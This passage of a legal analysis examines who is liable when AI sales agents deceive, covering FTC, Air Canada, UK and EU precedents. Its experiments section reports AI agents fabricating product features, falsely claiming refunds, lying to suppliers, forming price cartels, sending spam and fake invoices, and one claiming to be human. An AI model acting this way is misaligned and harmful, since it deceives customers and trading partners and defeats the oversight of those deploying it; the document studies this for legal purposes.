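One of the FTC's five counts against Ruby concerned the fake profiles. The rest concerned privacy and data security, after hackers published information on 36 million users in 2015. Ruby accepted a judgment of $8.75 million but had to pay the FTC just $828,500 of it, plus the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. Fortune (2016) reports that the authorities suspended the rest of a combined $17.5 million because Ruby could not afford it. The roughly $1.66 million Ruby paid was about 3.5% of the site's estimated US revenue for 2015. Because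 of the other charges, neither settlement shows how large a penalty the false messages alone would have brought.

In the Ruby complaint, the FTC treated the bots' messages as the company's own statements. It alleged that "Defendants have represented" that real women were writing, and it relied on no theory of agency. That suggests the FTC would treat an AI agent's email the same way, though no court tested the approach because both companies settled. The approach was also uncontroversial on these facts, because Ruby's staff had made the profiles and the bots did what the company had designed them to do. The scheduling company's owner, by contrast, did not know that the agent would invent a dentist.

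### A lie the company did not want

The best guide to cases where a company did not want its salespeople to lie is *Standard Distributors, Inc. et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The company's encyclopedia salesmen told people that they were among a chosen few who would receive a free set and need only pay for ten years of supplements. Chase (1954) described how the company had tried to stop this. It investigated salesmen before hiring them and trained them in proper selling methods. Each one signed a pledge not to call the books free, on pain of dismissal, and received printed reminders several times a year. Salesmen also lost bonuses if a customer cancelled.

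The FTC found nothing to suggest that these efforts were not "earnest and honest". It still ordered the company to stop the misrepresentations, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the order. The salesmen had authority to sell the books, their lies helped to make the sales, and the company benefited. The FTC had proved only about 31 instances of misrepresentation over roughly nine years, during which more than 2,000 salesmen sold over 160,000 sets.

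Judge Learned Hand reasoned that this was fair because the principal selects the agent for a venture in which the principal has an interest, so the principal, rather than a stranger, should bear the risk that the agent will exceed its instructions. The same reasoning applies equally to a business that picks an AI agent and gives it the company's email account. The legal doctrine is harder to apply, because an AI agent is not a legal person.

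Section 5 avoids this problem in two ways. First, if the agent is only a tool, the email is the company's own statement, as the FTC assumed with the dating sites. Second, the ban on deceptive practices does not require the company to have acted through "another person", as CAN-SPAM's definition of "procure" does.

The second way is to argue that strict agency isn't needed. The court in *Standard Distributors* also upheld the order against the company's president, LeRoy Bimstein, even though the salesmen worked for the company, not him. Two of the three judges thought it was enough that he controlled what the salesmen should do and say, so far as anyone could. Chase dissented on this point because Bimstein had done his best to prevent the lies. Three years later, the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Goodman v. Federal Trade Commission* that courts applying statutes of this kind "are not concerned with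 the refinements of common-law definitions".

The scheduling company could reply that a salesman speaks for his employer, whereas an output nobody expected is a malfunction. This argument has some merit, but it fits poorly with a test that depends on how a reasonable reader understands a message, because the clinics saw an email from the company's account promoting its product. The argument would be stronger if the owner had set up the agent only to manage appointments and it had begun selling unprompted, although the email would look the same to the clinic.

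The FTC would have to prove more to hold the owner personally liable. Reavley (2009) set out the difference in *FTC v. Stefanchik*, a case about a scheme for getting rich by trading mortgages. John Stefanchik's company had hired an outside firm, Atlas, to market the scheme, and Atlas's telemarketers exaggerated what buyers could earn. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable because Atlas had apparent authority to act for it. It held Stefanchik himself liable because he could control the marketing and was at least recklessly indifferent to whether the claims were true. His lawyer had told him that he needed evidence for the claims, and coaches on the programme had warned him that the salespeople were misleading customers.

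An owner who had heard nothing about invented testimonials would have a much stronger defense than Stefanchik had. That ignorance would not help the company, because its liability did not depend on the owner's state of mind.

Stefanchik and his company had to pay $17.8 million, the full amount of Atlas's sales, although their royalty was 15% to 22%. The FTC could not get that money in the same way now, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that Section 13(b), the provision the FTC had long used to obtain refunds in court, does not authorise them. The Ruby complaint had also relied on Section 13(b).

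The main alternative for a plain Section 5 violation is Section 19 of the FTC Act. After the FTC has obtained a final order, a court can award money if a reasonable person would have known under the circumstances that the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". TechFreedom (2021), an advocacy group, argued that Congress set this higher bar to give businesses fair notice before they must pay. Inventing a customer is plainly dishonest, but it is less clear whether that is enough or whether the owner must also have had reason to know what the agent had done.

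A newer FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, avoids part of this difficulty. It forbids a business to write or create a testimonial from someone who does not exist. It also forbids a business to spread a false testimonial about its own product if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. If the agent's writing counts as the company's, the company created the fake dentist's testimonial and broke the first ban, even though it didn't know. Otherwise the FTC would have to use the second ban and show that the company should have known the testimonial was false. To win civil penalties under either ban, the FTC must prove that the company knew, though knowledge can be inferred from the circumstances, as under CAN-SPAM.

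### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

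Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". This famous argument is therefore the tribunal's reading of Air Canada's position, not a quotation from the airline.

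Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The flights had cost C$1,630.36 and would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced rate, so the damages came to C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees raised the total to C$812.02.

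The decision is well known, but other courts do not have to follow it. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

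The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, which differs from deception under Section 5. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong and that the airline had been negligent. Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that proved it had tested its chatbot carefully might have won, even if the chatbot had given the same wrong answer.

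Few of the clinics in the running example could bring such a claim, because most would have deleted the email and lost nothing. A clinic that bought the software because of the fake dentist would have a loss to claim for if the software was worth less than it had paid. It might still have trouble establishing a duty of care, which Rivers based on the existing relationship between a service provider and its customer. The recipient of a cold email has no such relationship with the sender, at least until it replies. Rivers's reasoning about the website applies more easily, since an email account in the company's name is as much the company's own channel as a web page is.

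### British and European consumer law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law in the UK, issued guidance on AI agents in March 2026. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

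Consumer law places duties directly on the trader, so the CMA does not need vicarious liability to make this comparison. A trader whose marketing misleads consumers has broken the law, whether or not anyone else has.

In its guidance, the CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, monitor it regularly and fix its prompts quickly if something goes wrong, especially when it reaches large numbers of people. In one example, an agent runs a marketing campaign, and the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review the campaign regularly, especially what the agent is telling customers. If the agent isn't consistently making influencers label paid endorsements, for instance, the business should change the relevant prompts and workflows.

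Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of £1 million could face a fine of up to 30% of it. The Act lets the CMA decide, without first going to court, that a business has broken consumer law. According to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), the CMA regards these powers as covering AI agents' conduct.

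The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, so a court could read the Act differently. But a business that disagrees with the CMA would probably have to make its case on appeal, after the CMA had fined it.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines a trader as any person or company acting for business purposes, and includes "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". A business that uses an AI agent to sell its products is itself a trader, whether or not the agent counts as "anyone". The second part of the definition matters more for the company that hosts the agent, which might count as acting on that business's behalf.

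Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. A deployer might argue that it passes this test because it chose a reputable agent and supervised it properly.

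That would not help with a false statement, for which the directive has separate rules. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as bookable only through it. The agency had contracts guaranteeing this, but the hotels broke them. The court held that if a statement misleads consumers in the way the directive describes, it doesn't matter whether the trader was diligent. The agency was much like a business whose AI agent disobeys a clear instruction, except that the hotels were legal persons it could sue.

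Under EU law, a single mistake can be a misleading commercial practice, even if it is unintentional and affects only one person. The Court of Justice held this in *UPC Magyarország* (2015), where a Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong dates for a billing period. An EU passenger in Moffatt's position could therefore have argued that the chatbot's answer was unlawful without showing that the airline was careless.

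Neither the directive nor the CMA's guidance would protect the dental clinics, because both concern consumers. The EU and the UK have separate rules on advertising that misleads businesses. But if the scheduling company had sold a reminder app to patients, the consumer rules would have covered the invented dentist.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to relax the Act's timetable would have given some existing systems longer to mark AI-generated content, but it would not have changed this duty. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

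The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the example, that would normally be the agent service, not the scheduling company. One unanswered sales email may not count as a direct interaction. If a clinic in Dublin wrote back with a question and the agent replied under a human name, the argument for disclosure would be much stronger.

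The CMA reaches a similar result through the ban on misleading consumers, but puts the burden on the business that uses the agent. The business should tell people they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Such a disclosure would have addressed the main charge against JDI, whose customers paid because they thought a person had written to them. It would not solve the problem of the fake dentist, who would still be fake even if the email disclosed that AI wrote it.

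### Reasonable care

The deployer's best reply is that it did everything a sensible business would do. The owner in the original example can't say that, but a more careful owner might have told the agent never to invent customers, tested some drafts, and had an employee read a random 50 of the 1,000 emails before they went out. If ten of the 1,000 contained an invented testimonial, the employee would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them, in which case the company would send all ten despite having taken real precautions.

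| Claim | Is reasonable care a defence? | What else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order to stop a deceptive practice | No | Whether the FTC thinks the case is worth bringing |
| FTC civil penalty for a fake testimonial | Not in itself, but it makes knowledge harder to prove | The amount |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Nothing further, if the defence succeeds |
| EU ban on misleading statements | No | The amount of a fine |
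| EU professional-diligence test | Yes, if the care met the expected standard | The amount of a fine |
| CMA fine | The guidance mentions no such defence | Probably the amount |

The first answer is the least favourable to careful businesses, but it also concerns the mildest remedy. Standard Distributors did not have to pay for what its salesmen had already said, and the order exposed it to penalties only if the lies continued. Chase added that the FTC could consider a company's precautions and the small number of violations when deciding whether a case was in the public interest, since the problem might correct itself, but the company could not require it to.

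European authorities can likewise order a trader to stop misleading consumers without proving intent or negligence. When they set a fine, they have to consider factors such as how serious the practice was and what the trader did to repair the harm. An owner who stopped the agent within an hour and wrote to every recipient could therefore cite those steps to argue for a lower fine, even though the emails were still unlawful.

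The CMA's guidance is less clear. The CMA warns that a business "may break the law" if it fails to train its agents properly or to check that a supplier has done so, which could suggest that a business that did both would be safe. But it also says twice that the business is "ultimately" responsible if the agent does something illegal, which fits how the law treats misleading marketing by humans. The Act's criminal offences have a due diligence defence, but the business must prove that it took all reasonable precautions.

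Buying the agent from a well-known supplier is only weak evidence of care. Under the CMA's guidance, the deployer should discuss compliance with the supplier and check what the supplier has done about it. The FTC can sometimes pursue a toolmaker for its own part in a deception, but that does not release the business whose product the message promoted.

Arguing that a business took reasonable care is also different from arguing that the AI acted by itself, a defense that statutes in Utah and California restrict. The second argument can even undermine the first, because if a business claims that nobody could have predicted what its agent would write, that is a good reason for someone to have read the emails before they went out.

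The business also needs evidence of what it did. Air Canada offered none about its chatbot, and Rivers readily found that the airline had been careless. A deployer would do better with test results, the instructions it gave the agent, and a record of who reviewed which messages and what they changed.

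## Experiments in which selling agents deceive without being told to

Since 2025, researchers have had AI models sell goods in simulated and real markets and recorded what the models told buyers, suppliers and competitors. The results are evidence on whether a business is right when it says nobody could have predicted its agent's lie. No experiment reproduces the scheduling company's mailing, but several bear on whether a developer or deployer had reason to expect an agent to invent a dentist.

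### Training on what customers prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model is trained on customers' choices to write more of whatever sells. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one-paragraph pitches for electronic goods listed on Amazon. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product description. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who compared two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one.

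El and Zou trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like the pitch that most customers chose and discards the other pitch. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' comments, which may teach it what they liked about a pitch. Neither method penalised a false claim unless a customer objected to it.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product description, using a question based on Section 5 about unfair or deceptive practices.

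| Model and training method | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

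The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning alone, deception rose by 5.7%, which is less than the spread between repeated runs of the check. Qwen's flagged pitches rose much more in relative terms, but its sales barely improved, so it isn't clear that its misleading claims persuaded customers to buy.

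The absolute numbers are small. Text feedback raised Llama's flagged pitches from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. But for an agent that writes each email from scratch, the rate before training matters more than the increase. If each pitch independently had a 2.28% chance of being misleading, a batch of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing at least one misleading pitch.

One flagged pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Making that claim without evidence could be a problem under Section 5 even if the case really was silicone. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 sales pitches they checked, which is reassuring, but the sample is tiny. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers therefore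 reflected what persuades people fairly well, but they were less realistic about what happens after a lie, because real buyers can look things up and complain.

### Telling the agent to be honest

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found far more deception in a simulated online marketplace. Each AI merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, then wrote its own listing. Adding a feature the product lacked counted as fabrication, but correctly guessing an unseen feature did not. Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated features in 63% to 80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. No rewording of the instruction reliably solved the problem across models.

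The set-up made guessing tempting, since merchants had incomplete information and buyers favoured listings with more attractive features. But an owner who types "find customers" and supplies no customer stories leaves a similar gap, which the agent filled with the invented dentist. The simulation held a list of each product's true features, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

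Penalties worked better. The merchants fabricated much less when complaints cut their reputation and sales and a short note prompted them to consider what might have caused the loss. This matters for hosting platforms, which often can't verify a seller's claims but do receive complaints.

AI sellers can cheat without being told to pursue profit. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI experts selling treatments to customers who could not judge what they needed. In one version, a model with no stated objective always intended to provide the cheaper treatment and charge the higher price. Instructions to care about other people's outcomes eliminated the fraud. A rule making sellers liable for inadequate treatment stopped them from providing too little, but sellers who weren't told to care about others still overcharged when they could.

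Models also differ widely in how often they deceive without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models that dealt with customers, and counted lies only where the agent had passed a check that it knew what the customer was owed. The models lied in about a quarter of these cases without being told to deceive, and in 69% when told to. Without instruction, eleven of the models averaged about 38%, which implies that the other seven averaged only a few percent.

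Much of the deception falls short of an outright lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents from five models bargained over a price, and those with private information mostly misled the other side or withheld facts. Section 5 covers misleading omissions, so avoiding outright lies may not protect a seller. Using models to judge which statements are outright lies is also a problem, because GLM 5.2 classed statements that way more often than GPT-5.2 did.

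An honesty instruction may even make deception harder to prove. *Trilemma* (2026) gave 100 agents an employee's goal and a reason they were supposed to keep confidential. Adding a paragraph asking for honesty barely changed the number that made false claims, 28 compared with 30 without it. But only 12 of the 28 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30. The setting was not sales, but the result casts doubt on FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's confidence in audit trails, because a log might record a false statement without any sign that the model recognised it as false.

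### A simulated year of vending machines

The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business and deals with suppliers by email. Early failures looked more like confusion than fraud. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine, announced that the business was closing, and then sent an "emergency" email about fees charged afterwards.

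A harder version covers a simulated year and includes suppliers that try to exploit the agent. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

In a February 2026 experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned a record $8,017.59, partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. It also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had bought from others. It got a 40% discount by lying, according to Claude World. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. In a version of the experiment where agents compete, it organised a price-fixing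 cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reports.

Results varied among later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive tactics in the May model, though it still joined some price cartels and earned less than its predecessor. A post collected by Backlist attributes the lower earnings partly to the model's weakness against agents trying to exploit it, so honesty may not explain them. In June the deception returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a competing distributor, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

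Claude Opus 5 set a record in July, with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed reports that it also broke 11 agreements with rivals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published test results in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

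A defendant could fairly object that "whatever it takes" comes close to an instruction to cheat. Most of the documented lies were told to suppliers, and price-fixing falls under competition law, not the law of deceptive marketing. The refund in February is the clearest example of an agent deceiving a customer.

Another objection is that the models may have treated the exercise as a game. Manthorpe writes that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says the models in the July test knew it too. A model might lie more if no real person could be hurt, or behave better if it suspected a safety test, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

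### Real shops and real strangers

Anthropic's experiment with a real shop mostly produced bad business decisions. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent named Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Nothing suggests it did so to win a sale, but the claim would still have misled any customer who believed it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools had made the shop profitable by the second phase, although legal problems and manipulation by customers persisted.

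Office staff who know the shopkeeper is an experiment are unusual customers. The test closest to unsolicited marketing is Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), which gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible", and left them running for 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices, and earned nothing.

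Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News and sent them unsolicited mail. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to billing strangers through the payment service Stripe for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. The misconduct was far from uniform, since most of the models were inactive much of the time and one paused for more than 40 hours. But the recipients were real, and a small business owner might type a similar instruction.

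Andon Labs banned cold outreach when it ran a similar test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in late November. Models devised their own businesses and competed for profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the rules also required easy refunds and that all 15 businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest loss, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. A claimant could cite the ban on cold outreach as a precaution that an informed operator thought worth taking, though it doesn't prove that the agents would otherwise have sent spam.

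### What the results could prove in court

A negligence claimant need not show that the exact lie was foreseeable, so evidence that sales agents make false claims in general would help. The experiments also help where liability depends on what a defendant should have known, as under the FTC's rule on testimonials, or on what the circumstances implied, as under CAN-SPAM's rule on subject lines. By late 2026, a developer selling an autonomous sales agent would struggle to argue that invented product claims were unforeseeable.

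Anthropic would find that argument particularly hard to make, because it ran its own shop and, according to the post collected by Backlist, discussed Vending-Bench in the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model and its tests. The owner of the scheduling company has probably never read a system card. A court would have to ask what a small business buying such a service should have found out, and press reports of lying vending agents might count for more than a technical paper. This evidence would be harder to use against emails sent before it appeared.

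The evidence also has to be about the product in question. Findings about Fable 5 are weak evidence about an agent built on Opus 4.8, and the same model may behave differently with other instructions or tools. A developer could cite good results from its own tests as proof of care, and the claimant could respond with an outside test that found the opposite, as one did for Opus 5.

The Bottleneck Labs test and the iLands emails suggest that an agent with a vague money-making goal and an email account may well contact strangers. That is evidence of a foreseeable risk, but not that the owner wanted the emails sent, which the *Impulse Media* test for procuring required. The marketplace results weaken the defence that the owner told the agent to be honest, at least if nobody checked whether it obeyed.

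None of the experiments can show that a developer knew what a particular customer's agent was doing, and Lowry's case against OpenAI has the same gap. Even a developer that knew 2% of its model's pitches were misleading would not know which customers had sent them. Whether a toolmaker must have that specific knowledge to be liable is a separate legal question.

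## When a toolmaker answers for deception: Rytr, Qchex and LeadClick

A developer may know that its model sometimes invents customers but not know whose agents have done it. Whether that is enough for liability under Section 5 depends on how the law treats companies that supply others with the means to deceive. The FTC took a broad view of such liability in a 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing service, but abandoned that position at the end of 2025. Two federal appeals courts had earlier ruled against companies whose services helped other people's frauds: Qchex, which created checks online, and LeadClick, which ran an advertising network.

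### Two theories against a toolmaker

Under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, a company can itself break Section 5 by supplying the tool for someone else's deception. The doctrine comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold retailers clothes falsely labeled as wool. The retailers knew the truth, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible anyway, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers.

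The other theory is unfairness, which Section 5 bans separately from deception. The FTC must prove that the practice has substantially harmed consumers or probably will, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the practice's benefits, including any to competition, do not outweigh it. A small loss can count as substantial if it affects many people. Unlike deception, unfairness does not require a misleading statement, so the FTC can use this theory against a company that never communicated with the victims.

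### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including ones for emails, blog posts and story plots. One function, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews after the user chose a tone and typed a few keywords. In an example from the FTC's *Complaint*, someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text with any of the functions.

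In September 2024, three of the FTC's five commissioners voted to charge Rytr under both theories. They began with the details Rytr's tool had invented. The dog shampoo user had typed nothing about shedding, so anyone who posted the review as written would almost certainly be posting something false. They also argued that shoppers could not tell such reviews from real ones, and that honest businesses would lose sales to competitors that used them.

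The majority also had Rytr's usage records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 39,200 in December 2022, about 1,260 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. The FTC concluded from these numbers and the small amount of input required that the function had little or no legitimate use.

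Two consumer groups supported the case in public comments. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that people have no financial reason to pay for help describing their own experiences, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to target businesses and marketers. Consumer Reports (2024) answered the objection that the FTC was making toolmakers strictly liable for their customers' fraud. It argued that because the unfairness test weighs benefits against injury, a company only has to take precautions that prevent more harm than they cost, but should do more if its product's design makes harmful use likely. It compared this with nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005, in which the FTC had faulted companies for failing to anticipate attacks by outsiders.

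Rytr settled under an order that banned it for 20 years from offering any service dedicated to or marketed for writing reviews or testimonials. The order imposed no fine and did not restrict Rytr's other functions. When the FTC (2024) made the order final that December, it told critics it had not concluded that every review-writing service was illegal.

### The dissents and the reversal

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, disagreed in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use all of these to write lies. A consumer could use Rytr honestly by correcting the draft before posting it. The FTC had not identified a single published review that came from Rytr.

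Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker can be liable if its product is inherently deceptive or has no real use except to break the law, like the punch boards that retailers once bought to run illegal lotteries. He also accepted that suppliers can be liable if they make false claims that others repeat to consumers, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he thought the FTC must at least show that the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use it to violate Section 5.

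Ferguson's main precedent was *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963). A clockmaker had licensed its famous name to another company, which used the name to make buyers think the original firm still made the clocks. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it. Ferguson also drew on copyright law. The Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony liable for illegal copying on its Betamax video recorders, which had substantial lawful uses, but later ruled against makers of file-sharing software who had set out to promote infringement.

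Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, focused on unfairness. In a statement published with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), she called the alleged injury speculative and said that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. She argued that even an inaccurate draft could help, because someone who read that the shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that their own dog had shed more and add this to the review. She also stressed that users chose a review's tone, whether it was favourable, and whether to revise or post it.

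In December 2025, with Ferguson now chair, the FTC voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order. It concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, and that the original order therefore burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to look for such orders. Rytr consented to the change. According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC appears to have reopened and set aside a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in the past two decades.

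The FTC's new leadership dismissed the usage records because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone had used the reviews illegally, which was a real gap. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and a company that saw those figures would arguably have had "reason to know" under Ferguson's own rule. The majority that brought the case could have strengthened it by finding published copies of the reviews and showing that Rytr's staff had looked at the figures.

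No court ruled on either version of the FTC's argument. A future FTC could return to the 2024 theory, though it would have to explain why its predecessor was wrong.

### Qchex and LeadClick

Qchex let customers create a check by entering a name and a bank account number. It emailed the check to the recipient to print, or printed and mailed it. Fraudsters entered other people's account numbers, and for years Qchex did little to verify that its customers controlled the accounts they used. It eventually froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, after customers had used them to write over $400 million in checks.

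In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), named after a company behind Qchex, the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that creating and delivering checks for fraudsters was an unfair practice. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the court said that an injury can have more than one cause and that Qchex had contributed directly. Qchex did not have to intend the fraud to be liable, since it had plenty of reason to know that fraud was common. Victims could not reasonably avoid the injury, because many learned of Qchex only after the money had left their accounts. Even those whose banks reimbursed them had lost time. The defendants had to give up about $535,000 in revenue.

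Consumer Reports cited Qchex as a precedent for the Rytr case, but the two cases are only partly alike. Qchex sent a finished check to the person it would deceive, whereas Rytr's user still had to copy the text and decide where to post it.

LeadClick was more directly involved in the deception. LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss and colon-cleansing products, paid LeadClick for each customer it brought in, usually $35 to $45. LeadClick recruited affiliates to do the advertising and gave them most of the money. Some affiliates built fake news sites where supposed reporters described trying the products and losing weight. LeadClick's employees knew about these sites and told affiliates what to change on their pages. They also bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to affiliates that ran fake ones.

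The Second Circuit held LeadClick liable for deception in *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). A company that knows about a deception violates Section 5 if it takes part directly, or if it has authority to control the deceptive content and lets it continue. LeadClick met both tests, even though its affiliates had built the deceptive sites, and had to pay back $11.9 million. The FTC won money from both LeadClick and Qchex under Section 13(b), which it can no longer use to seek refunds after the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision.

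LeadClick's staff had seen particular fake sites. Qchex knew that its service attracted many fraudsters, and its practice of sending unverified checks was unfair whether or not it knew that a particular check was fraudulent. A developer that knows how often its model invents testimonials, but has seen none of the resulting emails, is closer to Qchex than to LeadClick.

### Paddle and the FTC's current approach to intermediaries

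Under Ferguson, the FTC has continued to pursue intermediaries. In June 2025 Paddle, a British payments company, agreed to pay $5 million to settle charges that it had processed payments unfairly and facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes. The FTC alleged that Paddle had given foreign sellers access to the US card system without screening them properly. Some of those sellers used fake virus warnings to frighten people into buying software or technical support.

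In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, defended both decisions. He cited Paddle as part of the agency's action against firms that help dishonest merchants collect money, and said that removing the Rytr order corrected a dangerous course. The two positions are compatible, because Paddle had handled payments in schemes with identifiable victims, while the FTC had found no victim of Rytr's reviews. But Paddle settled, so no court decided how much it should have known about those schemes.

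| Company | What it supplied | What it knew | What it could control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr | Draft reviews | Its records showed subscribers generating thousands of them | The drafting function | Settled in 2024; FTC set the order aside in 2025 |
| Qchex | Finished checks, sent to recipients | Fraud was common on its service | Whether to create and send each check | Liable for an unfair practice |
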